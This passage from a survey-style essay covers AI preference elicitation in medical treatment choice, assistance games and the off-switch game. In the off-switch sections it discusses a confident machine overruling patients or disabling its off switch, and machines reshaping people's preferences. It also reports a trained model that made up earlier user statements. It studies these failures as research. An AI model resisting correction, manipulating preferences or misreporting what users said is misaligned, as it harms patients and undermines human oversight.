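3. If the expected loss is below a limit set in advance, it stops and makes the recommendation.
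4. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest value of information, updates its probabilities and returns to the first step.

The first step requires only the average utility of each outcome. In the second, the program draws many possible patients at random from its current distribution, works out the best strategy for each, and averages how much they would lose by following the current recommendation instead.

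Each question is a single step of a standard gamble. The program asks the patient once, records whether her utility is above or below the stated probability, and often moves on to a different outcome. A full standard gamble would keep changing the probability until she could not choose.

The question could use any probability from 0 to 1, but Chajewska and colleagues proved that the most valuable one is always a point where two strategies tie. The surgery case has only one such point, u = 0.615. Suppose a hospital has no records and considers every u from 0 to 1 equally likely. Surgery then has an expected utility of 0.65, and medical care 0.575. Asking whether u is above 0.615 raises expected utility by 0.048. Asking whether it is above 0.5 raises it by 0.044, even though that question divides the possibilities in half. The gain is smaller because a patient with a u of 0.55 would answer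 yes and receive medical care when surgery suits her better.

The researchers also proved that the number of probabilities worth considering grows only in proportion to the size of the decision tree, which makes the search practical.

### What the experiments found

The data were the utilities of 51 women considering prenatal diagnosis, from an earlier study in San Francisco. The researchers used four-fifths of the women to estimate the program's prior and the rest to test its recommendations, then rotated the groups. They repeated the test for every possible age of the mother, assuming that utilities do not change with age. The ranges in this table cover these ages.

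| | Looser limit on expected loss | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Most questions for any woman | 16 | 16 |
| Average loss of utility | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest loss for any woman | 0.28 | 0.087 |

Two to four questions is few for a model with more than 70 outcomes. Many outcomes are too unlikely to affect the choice, so the program never needs to ask about them. An earlier method, described in *Utility elicitation as a classification problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 1998), needed many more questions in the same domain and gave no guarantee about the remaining loss.

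The average loss is small, but with the looser limit one woman lost 0.28, three times what the answer was worth in the surgery case. A clinic that cared about its worst mistakes would want the stricter limit and would have to ask the extra questions.

The questions were also fairly easy. People answer most reliably when the stated probability is far from the point at which they cannot choose. The program's first question was on average 0.41 away from that point, the second 0.21 and the third 0.13. An ordinary interview keeps moving towards that point, where people make the most mistakes.

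However, these were simulations that took the women's answers from utilities already on record, so the simulated women never got tired or contradicted themselves. The program also treated each answer as certain. If a real patient misunderstood a question, the program would rule out her true utility and could not recover it by asking more questions.

A systematic bias would be harder to deal with than an occasional slip, because asking the patient again would produce the same answer. Under the correction for distorted probabilities discussed earlier, a patient who is indifferent at 0.75 really values dependent survival at about 0.57. If asked about a gamble at 0.615, she would choose dependent survival. The program would then infer that u is above 0.615 and recommend medical care, although she should have surgery according to the corrected figure.

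### How far AI had overlooked the problem

Russell finds it unclear why AI researchers mostly failed to notice that a system must be uncertain about its objective. Chajewska and colleagues did notice, and illustrated the point with a medical decision in a 2000 paper. They credited Jimison and colleagues with suggesting in 1992 that programs should represent uncertainty about utilities when explaining medical models to their users. Parr, who co-wrote the 2000 paper, had also written a 1995 paper with Russell on decisions under uncertainty about the state of the world.

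But Russell qualified his claim with "for the most part", and his contemporary Boutilier supports him. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) wrote that researchers had explored the trade-off between the effort of asking and the quality of the decision "very little", and called the work of Chajewska and colleagues "the chief exception". So the idea was available, with a worked medical example, but few researchers had taken it up.

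### Looking more than one question ahead

Chajewska and colleagues valued each question as if it were the last one the program would ask. They knew this was a shortcut, because a full calculation would have to cover every possible sequence of questions and answers. Boutilier showed that this shortcut can fail badly.

His example has seven outcomes, the first six of which are arranged in a circle. The patient loves two adjacent outcomes in the circle, giving them utilities of about 0.95, and cares very little for the other four, at about 0.05. All six adjacent pairs are equally likely to be the two she loves. The seventh outcome is a safe one that everybody values at about 0.75. One treatment guarantees the safe outcome, and each of the other six gives an even chance of the two outcomes in one adjacent pair.

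With no questions, the safe treatment is best. Suppose the program asks about the second outcome and she says she loves it. Her other favourite is then either the first or the third. A treatment aimed at the first and second scores 0.95 if that is her pair and 0.5 if it is not, which averages 0.725, still below 0.75. No single answer changes the recommendation, so each question on its own has a value of zero. Yet two or three well-chosen questions always identify the pair and raise the score from 0.75 to 0.95. With Boutilier's deduction of 0.02 per question, asking them would lower the score by about 0.05 in total.

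According to Boutilier, a program that looks only one question ahead asks nothing here and recommends the safe treatment. The stopping rule from 2000 would indicate that the program should continue, because the expected loss from stopping is about 0.2, but the program would have no basis for choosing a question.

Boutilier's solution was to plan the whole conversation as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a model of step-by-step decisions in which the true state is hidden. The hidden state is the patient's utilities, which stay fixed throughout. At each step the program either asks a question, which carries a penalty, or makes its final recommendation. Answers may be wrong with a known probability, so one mistaken answer no longer rules out the patient's true utilities.

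He could solve this only approximately. With four outcomes and six possible decisions, most of the calculation took over three hours on a computer of the time, although the program then chose each question in hundredths of a second. He reported that it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, and he called the results preliminary. His largest general test had 20 outcomes, far fewer than the prenatal model. *Preference Construction* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences and concentrates on the promising ones.

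There is no evidence that looking one question ahead did serious harm in the prenatal model, where average losses were low. The danger is probably greatest when several treatments each suit a small group of patients and a mediocre alternative is acceptable to everyone.

### Priors learned from the wrong patients

A wrong prior can do more damage than a poor sequence of questions, because it can stop the program from asking any. Suppose the program's prior, based on a hospital's records, is that 95% of patients have a u of 0.3 and 5% have 0.9, but the hospital's actual patients are evenly divided between the two. The program calculates that asking is worth 0.05 × 0.185, or about 0.009. If its limit is 0.01, it recommends surgery to everyone without asking anything. The real average loss is 0.0925, ten times its estimate.

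The prenatal data could well have been unrepresentative. Chajewska and Koller explain that the researchers began with 70 women from one centre and kept the 51 who completed the whole interview. All of them came from a counselling session for women who had not yet decided which test to have or, in some cases, whether to have one. Women with firm views against testing would have had less reason to attend. In the experiments the program usually overestimated its remaining loss, so it seldom stopped too early. But the women used to test the program came from the same group as those who supplied the prior, so this finding is reassuring only for women like them.

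Visible characteristics may be a poor guide to what a patient wants. Karni, Leshno and Rapaport, in *Helping Patients and Physicians Reach Individualized Medical Decisions*, elicited attitudes to risk from women answering questions about prenatal tests, and found no systematic pattern that demographic or medical characteristics could explain. Schneider and colleagues found a similar result for health states in general. Chajewska and Koller instead looked for groups in the utilities themselves. A model with three types of women fitted best, though they thought the sample was too small to show the true structure. They also suggested using the model to flag patients whose answers are unusual, so that an interviewer can check those answers with further questions.

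A program can also do without a prior. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier choose the option whose largest possible loss is smallest, and ask questions that reduce that loss. If u could be anything from 0 to 1, the most a patient could lose by having surgery is 0.25, when u is 1, and the most she could lose by having medical care is 0.40, when u is 0. The rule therefore favours surgery until she answers a question. It would do so even if nearly every earlier patient had put u close to 1, because avoiding the risk of a misleading prior also means ignoring an accurate one.

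Even with an accurate prior, a program can average over possible patients only if their utilities are on a comparable scale, as Boutilier mentions in a footnote. The calculation in the surgery case assumes that the difference between recovery and death matters equally to both kinds of patient. If it mattered 12% more to the kind with u = 0.9, medical care would have the higher expected utility before any questions were asked. The same difficulty arises in combining the utilities of several real people, but with a single patient a clear answer removes it, because the program no longer has to weigh one possible patient against another.

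### What it costs to ask

Interviewers told Chajewska and Koller that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few questions, as people tire. This is a reason to prefer a program that asks four questions over an interview that lasts hours, but some people do not finish even a manageable questionnaire. In the study by Karni and colleagues, 70 of 94 women completed the required questions about chorionic villus sampling, and only 40 of 82 completed those about amniocentesis. The figures do not show why the others stopped. Most of those who finished gave sensible answers, with at most 9% saying they would pay as much to avoid a financial risk as they could lose from it.

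Chajewska and colleagues suggested including the mental effort of each question in the calculation, since some questions are harder than others. In the surgery case, a question is worth asking if the patient's effort is equivalent to 0.05, but not if it is equivalent to 0.10. But someone has to put a number on that effort, and a designer who does so decides how much a frail patient's attention is worth compared with her chance of the right treatment. This is another value judgement that the method was supposed to leave to her.

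*When to Ask a Question* (2026) models a language model that must satisfy n preferences. It asks about k of them and guesses the rest, getting B wrong, and the user's utility is n − k − B. A question therefore lowers utility as much as a wrong guess. For yes-or-no preferences, guesses are wrong at most half the time, so asking is worthwhile only when the answer also improves the guesses about other preferences. Weighting questions and wrong guesses equally may be sensible for the layout of a document. In a treatment decision, however, one wrong guess about how a patient values dependent survival could outweigh any number of questions, so the model would need a much larger penalty for wrong guesses than for questions.

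### Questions from language models

Asking a sick person to consider a gamble between dependent survival and death is unnatural. Language models (programs trained on large amounts of text, such as ChatGPT) can hold an ordinary conversation instead, and *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* suggests that they could become the main tool for helping some patients explore their values. Its demonstration with GPT-4 was a proof of concept.

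Current language models do not reliably find out what users want on their own. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, cite an evaluation in which 29% of leading models' attempts to learn users' preferences led to answers that suited the users worse than a generic reply. Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, attribute this weakness to models not explicitly tracking how uncertain they are about the user's preferences. Models can also give too much weight to irrelevant details of the conversation.

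Both groups return to the approach of 2000. Bose and colleagues' system learns which preferences tend to go together from complete profiles of earlier users, then uses each answer from a new user to update its probabilities for that person's other preferences. After five questions, its replies matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. The system has about 12,000 adjustable numbers, while the trained model has 8 billion. When two users answered the same question differently, the system asked each a different question next 39–62% of the time, compared with at most 28% for the trained model.

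Tiwari and colleagues use a language model to hold the conversation, while a separate program tracks the probabilities and chooses the questions. If a patient in the surgery case said that she could not bear to have her daughter wash her, such a system could count this as evidence that u is low and combine it with her answers to formal questions. It also accepts strict rules that exclude an option altogether. These rules can represent a patient who refuses blood transfusions on any terms, which is hard to do with a utility between 0 and 1.

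None of these results comes from patients choosing a treatment. Tiwari and colleagues tested their system on simulated investors. Bose and colleagues included medical questions, but their simulated users differed in how they wanted an answer explained, for instance in how much detail. *BED-LLM* (2025) reports better film recommendations when a language model chooses its questions by similar calculations, also with simulated users. The women in the prenatal study were real people facing the decision, but their answers came from records.

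Most of the newer systems also ask the question that gives them the most information, which is not always the one that most improves the decision. In the case where u was either 0.7 or 0.9, a question that separates the two values is very informative but does not change the treatment. *VISTA* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It chooses survey questions for what they reveal about the particular answers it needs to predict, rather than for how much they reduce its overall uncertainty about the user, and it can stop earlier with some users than with others. A medical version would still have to connect those predictions to each treatment's possible outcomes and their probabilities.

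Eliciting a preference also achieves little if the model then ignores it. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) starts from preferences that patients have already stated, and tries instructions such as requiring the model to list them and explain how each affected its recommendation. Seeing this list would let a patient correct mistakes, including any the system had introduced. Bose and colleagues found that their comparison model, trained by reinforcement learning with a more talkative simulated user, learned to make up earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user went along with them, as a tired patient might.

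## Assistance games, in which a system learns preferences from behaviour

Besides answering a program's questions, patients show what they want by refusing a drug, missing an appointment or asking when they can go home. Russell counts inaction, requests, commands and permissions as evidence about preferences, along with choices. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he based such machines on three principles:

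1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. What people do is the ultimate source of information about their preferences.

The AI Clinician's reward of +100 for survival conflicts with the first two of Russell's principles, because it makes survival the objective and treats that objective as certain. Under Russell's principles, survival would matter only as much as it matters to the patient, which the machine would have to learn.

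### The game with one person

An *assistance game* is a model in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing them in advance, and learns about them from what the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the version with one person.

| Part of the game | Symbol | In the surgery case |
|---|---|---|
| States of the world | S | The patient's condition and test results |
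| The person's possible actions | A^H | Answering, consenting, refusing |
| The machine's possible actions | A^R | Asking, proposing, waiting |
| Probabilities of the next state | T | The chances of recovery, dependent survival and death |
| Payoff parameters, which only the person knows | θ | The patient's value of u |
| Payoff, the same for both players | R | The utility of the outcome |
| Starting probabilities, which both players know | P0 | u is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9 |
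| Discount factor, from 0 to 1 | γ | How much less a later payoff counts |

At each step both players see the current state and choose an action. Both then receive the payoff R, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. They try to maximise the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on, where R₀ is the payoff at the first step. The patient teaches and the machine learns only because better information leads to better treatment later, since the sum includes no separate reward for either.

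Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game reduces to a POMDP, the kind of model Boutilier used to plan a whole conversation. They also proved that the players can act optimally using only the current state and the machine's posterior for θ. A clinical system could therefore discard the transcript of a conversation and keep only the patient's condition and the system's probabilities for u. But the method requires planning the patient's actions as well as the machine's, as if the two had agreed on a joint strategy beforehand, which the researchers admit is infeasible with real people.

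### How it differs from inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, as Ng and Russell defined it in 2000, means working out from measurements of someone's behaviour over time which reward function, or objective, that person is optimising. The usual methods assume that the person acts as if unobserved and does what is best for the task at hand.

In an assistance game, the machine's payoff is the person's own reward. If the machine watches someone make coffee every morning, it gains by bringing coffee to that person. A machine that adopted the inferred reward as its own would instead seek coffee for itself.

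The assumption that people act as if unobserved is harder to fix, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show why with an example. A woman makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. She values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.49. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own work is worth only 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own work and gains about 4 from the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

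Patients can teach the system in the same way. A woman may describe how her mother hated being bedridden. Telling the story does nothing for her own health, but she expects it to affect the advice she gets.

A program that does not allow for people trying to teach it can be impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) proves a limit on what inverse reinforcement learning can infer from one action that suits several goals. Its example is a robot that helps to stack blocks, but the same arithmetic applies in a hospital.

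Suppose a program assigns a 20% probability that a patient wants only comfort and an 80% probability that she wants every available treatment. Patients who want comfort always decline a certain optional scan. Those who want treatment don't mind either way, so half of them decline. If this patient declines, the probability that she wants comfort rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third. The program still plans for full treatment, as it would if she accepted the scan.

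Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead propose a program that expects people to choose actions partly for what those actions convey. A patient who wanted treatment, and knew that the program was drawing conclusions from her choices, would accept the scan because she would lose nothing by it. Declining is therefore clear evidence that a patient wants comfort. The two prove that this method solves the whole game in one step if the person can signal any goal without giving anything up.

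They argue that such a program responds better to people even when its model of them is inaccurate. This helps in stacking blocks, where the person can see the result of a signal and try another. But a patient might decline a scan because she is claustrophobic, and the program would then treat a false conclusion as certain. Treatment choices also usually have downsides for the patient, so she would probably do better to signal her preferences in words.

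### Why an uncertain machine defers

Uncertainty about preferences can give a machine a reason to let people overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off. In the surgery case, acting at once means operating without asking, and switching off means the patient gets medical care instead.

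Let U = 0.40 − 0.65u be the gain from surgery compared with medical care. U is 0.205 for a patient with u = 0.3 and −0.185 for a patient with u = 0.9, and both kinds of patient are equally likely.

As calculated earlier, operating without asking yields 0.66, while giving each patient the treatment that suits her yields 0.7525. A machine that defers, by letting an informed patient choose, therefore gains 0.0925, the value of information. For any prior, if the person always picks the option that is better for her, the gain from deferring is the smaller of these two amounts:

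E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0)  and  E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)

In the surgery case they are 0.1025 and 0.0925. Neither can be negative, so deferring to such a person never does harm. Deferring helps whenever the machine assigns positive probability both to surgery being better and to surgery being worse. A machine that is certain about u gains nothing by deferring.

The patient's decision must also depend on what she wants. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring to her would yield 0.655, and the machine would do better to operate.

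Real patients are between these extremes. If a patient picks the worse option with probability e, deferring to her yields 0.7525 − 0.195e, which is more than 0.66 as long as e is below about 0.47. Almost any patient who does better than a coin toss should therefore decide for herself. The requirement is this low because the machine's estimates for the two treatments are nearly equal, at 0.66 and 0.65. It becomes much stricter as the machine grows more confident about which treatment is better.

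| Machine's probability that u is 0.3 | Highest error rate at which deferring still wins |
|---|---|
| 50% | 47% |
| 80% | 18% |
| 95% | 4.5% |
| 99% | 0.9% |

### What weakens the result

A wrong prior can stop a machine from deferring, just as it can stop a program from asking questions. A machine that is 95% sure that u is 0.3 would overrule a patient who is wrong one time in ten. If patients are in fact evenly divided, overruling them loses 0.073 on average.

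Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine is most useful when its uncertainty about people's preferences matches the evidence. With too little uncertainty it resists correction, and with too much it can't identify a sensible plan to propose. In their simulations, making the machine more deferential than the evidence justified reduced its usefulness more when it had more options to choose from.

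Some of their calculations assume that the machine's uncertainty follows a bell curve and that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes these assumptions as typically unrealistic, and works out the robot's choice for any prior and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers people with limited powers of reasoning who send the machine messages about their preferences. In this model too, a machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility, though the table above shows that uncertainty isn't always enough.

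Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine should sometimes refuse to defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. A medical equivalent is a delirious patient who tries to leave intensive care. But the same calculation would let a confident machine overrule a competent adult whom it expects to make mistakes. Most people think a competent patient may refuse surgery however poor her judgement, and no term in the calculation represents that right. A designer who accepts the right would have to add it as a fixed rule.

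The deference result also assumes that waiting does no harm. If a patient is bleeding and the delay lowers her expected utility by more than 0.0925, the machine should operate without waiting. The result also assumes that the patient's decision is the machine's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, consult those sources and then decide by itself. A hospital program might similarly question the relatives and go ahead without asking the patient.

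Another difficulty is that the patient may still be learning what she wants. Suppose half the patients with u = 0.9 underestimate how well they would adapt to dependence, and so choose surgery. Deferring then yields about 0.706, which is still better than 0.66 because the machine would have operated on these patients anyway. The greater harm is that the machine would learn the wrong preferences. Three quarters of patients would choose surgery, so it would infer that 75% have a low u, when the true figure is 50%. It would then be more confident that the next patient has a low u, and less likely to defer.

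Before they choose, such patients might benefit from meeting people who live with dependence. A machine playing the basic game has no reason to arrange this, because the game assumes that the person already knows θ. Russell cites *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, a 2019 paper by Chan and colleagues, as extending the game to people who do not know θ.

The basic game also keeps θ fixed. Russell warns that if preferences can change, a machine may gradually mould them into ones that are easier to satisfy. In the surgery case, the best treatment scores 0.245 more for a patient with u = 0.9 than for one with u = 0.3. A machine scored on the patient's final preferences could therefore raise its score by persuading her to accept dependence. Good rehabilitation counsellors also help people accept disability, and it is hard to write a payoff that allows counselling but rules out manipulation.

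*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that the off-switch model does not fit Russell's principles at all, because the robot never learns the person's preferences. That description is fair, since the game ends after one decision and the robot benefits from what the person knows without having to learn it. The general assistance game does include learning, but it is much harder to solve.

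### How far such games can be solved

Assistance games are hard to solve because the machine must plan for everything it might learn later. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that reduces the computation by an exponential factor, using the fact that the person already has all the relevant information. The method also works for people who are not perfectly rational. Even so, the games researchers studied usually had around ten possible goals or fewer.

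In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. An assistant helps a player build a house in a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. Only the player can see the plan of the finished house. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each containing air or one of nine kinds of block. The player and the assistant both gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed, and lose a point for each one wrongly placed or removed.

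A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed to train an assistant to help a person build a house. Most blocks that the untrained assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even the best of several modified versions built only about 7% of the house. One modification rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which the researchers warn could be dangerous because an assistant might gain by preventing the person from acting. A hospital program might have a similar incentive if it were scored on how many of its own recommendations doctors carry out.

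AssistanceZero, the method that worked, extends AlphaZero, the program that taught itself Go and chess. It separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each cell, what the player will do next, which action looks promising and how much future payoff to expect. The program uses these estimates to simulate many continuations before it acts.

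Training also required a simulated person for the assistant to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in a game over 18 sessions and compared eight ways of modelling them. Although the game had a visible goal, models that assumed people act optimally to maximise the payoff built much faster than the real players and predicted their actions badly. The most useful models combined imitation of the recordings with some planning.

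The researchers compared AssistanceZero with an assistant they had trained to imitate an expert human helper, a method similar to an early stage of chatbot training. They tested both assistants with a simulated player and then with real players.

| Assistant | Actions by simulated player | Share of house built by assistant | Real players' rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
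| Trained to imitate a human helper | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than without help. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others with the same fault.

This is good evidence that a machine can learn a complicated goal by watching someone work towards it. But patients don't have a plan in front of them as the players did, and surgeons can't reverse an operation the way a player could quickly undo a mistake. The researchers could also score every action exactly because they had the finished design, but hospitals have no comparable record of what each patient wanted.

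Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the approach to language models by treating each message as a move in the game. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called REVOIR, which is similar but needs no training. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions. REVOIR asks a question only if the expected improvement in the result is worth the user's effort.

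The researchers tested REVOIR on cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56–59% of these preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, it asked fewer clarifying questions when users could correct its answer afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when set to reason for longer, even though the requests were just as ambiguous.

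In cooking, acting first and accepting a correction later is often sensible, because a cook can pour away the wrong milk. A correction after surgery is worth very little, so the same calculation would favour asking beforehand. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead, which can fail in the way Boutilier described. All the users were simulated, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that testing with real people is an important next step.

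### What a clinical version would do

In the surgery case, a program in a clinical assistance game would start with the patient's test results and a prior for u, then observe what she says and does. Suppose 60% of patients with u = 0.9 ask early on whether they could manage at home with help, but only 20% of those with u = 0.3 do. If this patient asks, the probability that her u is 0.9 rises from 0.5 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. Medical care now has an expected utility of 0.7625 and surgery 0.675, so the program changes its provisional recommendation to medical care without having asked her anything.

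A direct question about dependent survival would still be worth about 0.05, since there is a one in four chance that surgery suits her better. The program should ask unless the effort of answering would outweigh that benefit for her. It would then propose a treatment, explain the likely outcomes and wait for her decision. If she refused, it would use the refusal as further evidence about u and reconsider the proposal.

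The 60% and 20% are invented, and a real system would need good estimates of them, which hospital records may not provide. The designers would also have to decide whose behaviour counts. If a doctor operates the program, it will mostly observe the doctor's behaviour, which may be a poor guide to what the patient wants. Including the doctor and the relatives as separate players would make this a game with several people, who may have reasons to misreport what they want.

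The experiments with AssistanceZero, REVOIR and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's method involved houses, general-knowledge questions, cooking and toy blocks, but none involved patients choosing a treatment. Researchers could first run a clinical assistance game during ordinary consultations without showing anyone its recommendations. They could then interview each patient about dependent survival and check whether the program's estimate of u falls on the same side of 0.615 as hers.

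## The case for leaving value judgements to patients and public procedures

Suppose a program passed the test just described, and its estimate of u fell on the correct side of 0.615 for every patient. A hospital could then skip the conversation and send each patient to the operating theatre or the ward based on the estimate. Every patient would get the treatment that suited them, but many would probably still object that nobody had asked their permission.

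People who would leave value judgements to patients and public procedures think this objection is the important one, because for them the main question is who has the authority to decide, and better estimates of preferences do not answer it. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* distinguishes a right decision, which is morally correct, from a legitimate one, which a person or procedure with proper authority has made. Someone can accept a "not guilty" verdict from a fair trial as legitimate and still think the defendant did it. The hospital that skips the conversation has the reverse problem, because its treatments suit its patients but it had no authority to impose them.

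### Watson for Oncology and hidden values

Watson for Oncology was an IBM program that ranked treatments for cancer patients. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, trained it on the hospital's own patient and treatment data. The ASCO Post's *Confronting the Criticisms Facing Watson for Oncology* describes the complaint that its advice therefore favoured that hospital's treatments and might not suit patients elsewhere. The treatments a hospital favours partly reflect value judgements, such as how much sickness from chemotherapy is worth enduring for a few more months of life.

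Medicine has moved away from paternalism, in which doctors decide what is best for patients, and towards shared decision-making, in which the doctor supplies evidence and the patient supplies values. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, used Watson as an example to argue that systems with fixed and hidden value judgements could reverse this. Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, quotes McDougall's two reasons. The values behind the ranking do not come from the individual patient, and nothing about the system prompts doctor or patient to notice that the choice involves values, so they may think the computer has worked out the right answer.

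In the surgery case, a program like Watson with u fixed at 0.6 would rank surgery first for everyone. A patient with a u of 0.9 could refuse surgery, but she would be arguing against the ranking without knowing that 0.6 was an assumption rather than a medical finding. McDougall therefore objects to leaving the discussion of a patient's values until after the program has ranked the options.

Her remedy is *value-flexible* AI, which responds to each patient's values and treatment goals and helps doctors discuss them. In the surgery case, a value-flexible program might ask about dependent survival before ranking the treatments. It could also show the patient that the ranking reverses at 0.615, so that she knows how much her answer matters.

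Di Nucci thinks learning systems are better placed than overworked oncologists to take account of differences between patients. He also argues that a hospital can delegate the gathering of evidence to Watson while doctor and patient still choose the treatment, and that doctors put pressure on patients with or without a computer. But he worries that including the patient's point of view in Watson's calculations could make its advice opaque and no longer purely medical, which fits badly with his praise for personalised recommendations. A program could avoid this problem by showing the medical probabilities separately from the patient's values.

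McDougall answered in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) that such systems bring risks and opportunities. She and Di Nucci both want patients' values to count, and they differ mainly over how much harm a ranked list does. *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) suggests measuring this harm with *value-congruence*, a test from research on decision aids that compares the treatments patients end up with against their values. In the divided group, where half the patients have a u of 0.3 and half 0.9, a program that led everyone to surgery would score 50%, but the hospital that never asks anybody would score 100%. Value-congruence can show that a program is misleading patients, but not that they have lost the power to decide.

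### Whose attitude to risk should govern

One of the value judgements in a ranking is how much risk to take. The patient interviewed earlier gave dependent survival a utility of 0.5 in the time trade-off, which does not involve chance. By expected utility she should have surgery, which scores 0.65 against 0.575. Makins discusses a rival theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that adds a risk function, r, to the usual probabilities and utilities. In the surgery case Buchak's theory gives these scores:

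- Surgery: r(0.70) × u + r(0.60) × (1 − u)
- Medical care: r(0.95) × u + r(0.20) × (1 − u)

The first probability in each line is the chance of surviving and the second is that of recovering. If r(p) = p, the scores are expected utilities. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which gives less weight to the chance of a better result. With u at 0.5, surgery then scores 0.425 and medical care 0.471, and the threshold for surgery falls from 0.615 to about 0.437. A risk-neutral doctor could agree with this patient on every probability and utility and still recommend surgery.

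Makins argues that doctors should defer to the patient's attitude to risk for the same reasons they already defer to patients about outcomes, which are respect for autonomy and the duty to do patients good. People's preferences either determine what is good for them or are strong evidence of it, and those preferences cover risks as well as outcomes.

Makins qualifies this by concluding that doctors should defer to the attitude to risk that the patient endorses on reflection. Buchak regards an attitude to risk as part of how people pursue their goals, not as something they want, and doctors don't have to copy everything about how a patient pursues her goals. If a patient agonises over decisions, for example, her doctor doesn't need to agonise for her. Some people also dislike their own attitude to risk, such as a habitually cautious person who wishes to be bolder.

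Relying on the attitude a patient would have on reflection helps when somebody else has to choose, but it also gives that person an excuse to set aside what the patient says. A surgeon who likes operating may believe that a timid patient would, on reflection, want to be brave. It would be safer to count a reflective attitude only if the patient has expressed it. A patient who can choose for herself is free to act on whatever attitude she has, so the question matters most when a program ranks the options before she chooses.

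### Can a program respect a right to decide?

A designer of preference-learning systems can reply that patients' authority is easy to include. The program could add a bonus to its score whenever the patient's own decision prevails, or it could follow a fixed rule, of the kind mentioned earlier, never to treat a competent patient without consent.

The bonus for deferring works only if the program assigns the patient a low enough error rate. Without the bonus, the earlier program, which gave a 95% probability to a u of 0.3, would overrule a patient with an assumed error rate of 10%. Operating scores 0.633 and deferring about 0.622, so a bonus of 0.02 is enough to make it defer. If the assumed error rate is 50%, deferring scores about 0.540 and the same bonus is far too small, even though the patient has the same right to refuse.

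A fixed rule applies however confident the program is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that keep some values within a set range and maximise others, and a consent rule could work this way. So a program that learns preferences can also respect a veto, as the reply says. But the program does not learn the veto from those preferences. Somebody had to decide that competent patients have the last word, and who counts as competent.

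The consent rule also applies only to the final step. The program would still choose which treatments to mention and in what order, and a patient might consent to the first without hearing of the third. McDougall's proposal concerns this earlier choice.

### Rules for sharing limited care

A patient can refuse an operation, but she can't decide alone who gets the last bed in intensive care, because other people need it and taxpayers or insurers pay for it. Somebody has to balance their claims against hers.

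*Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels, 2000) reports that some countries first asked national commissions to write principles for setting health care priorities, but the principles were too general and unclear to use. Daniels, a philosopher, expects reasonable people to go on disagreeing. Suppose a health service can either give one very ill patient 0.5 QALYs or give ten mildly ill patients 0.06 each. Someone who adds up benefits would treat the ten, who gain 0.6 in total, while someone who puts the worst off first would treat the one. Measuring the patients' health more accurately would not end the disagreement.

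People who disagree about the principle may still accept the same way of deciding. Daniels and James Sabin proposed such a procedure in 1997 and called it *accountability for reasonableness*. *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* lists its four conditions:

1. Publicity: the decision-makers publish their decisions and the reasons for them.
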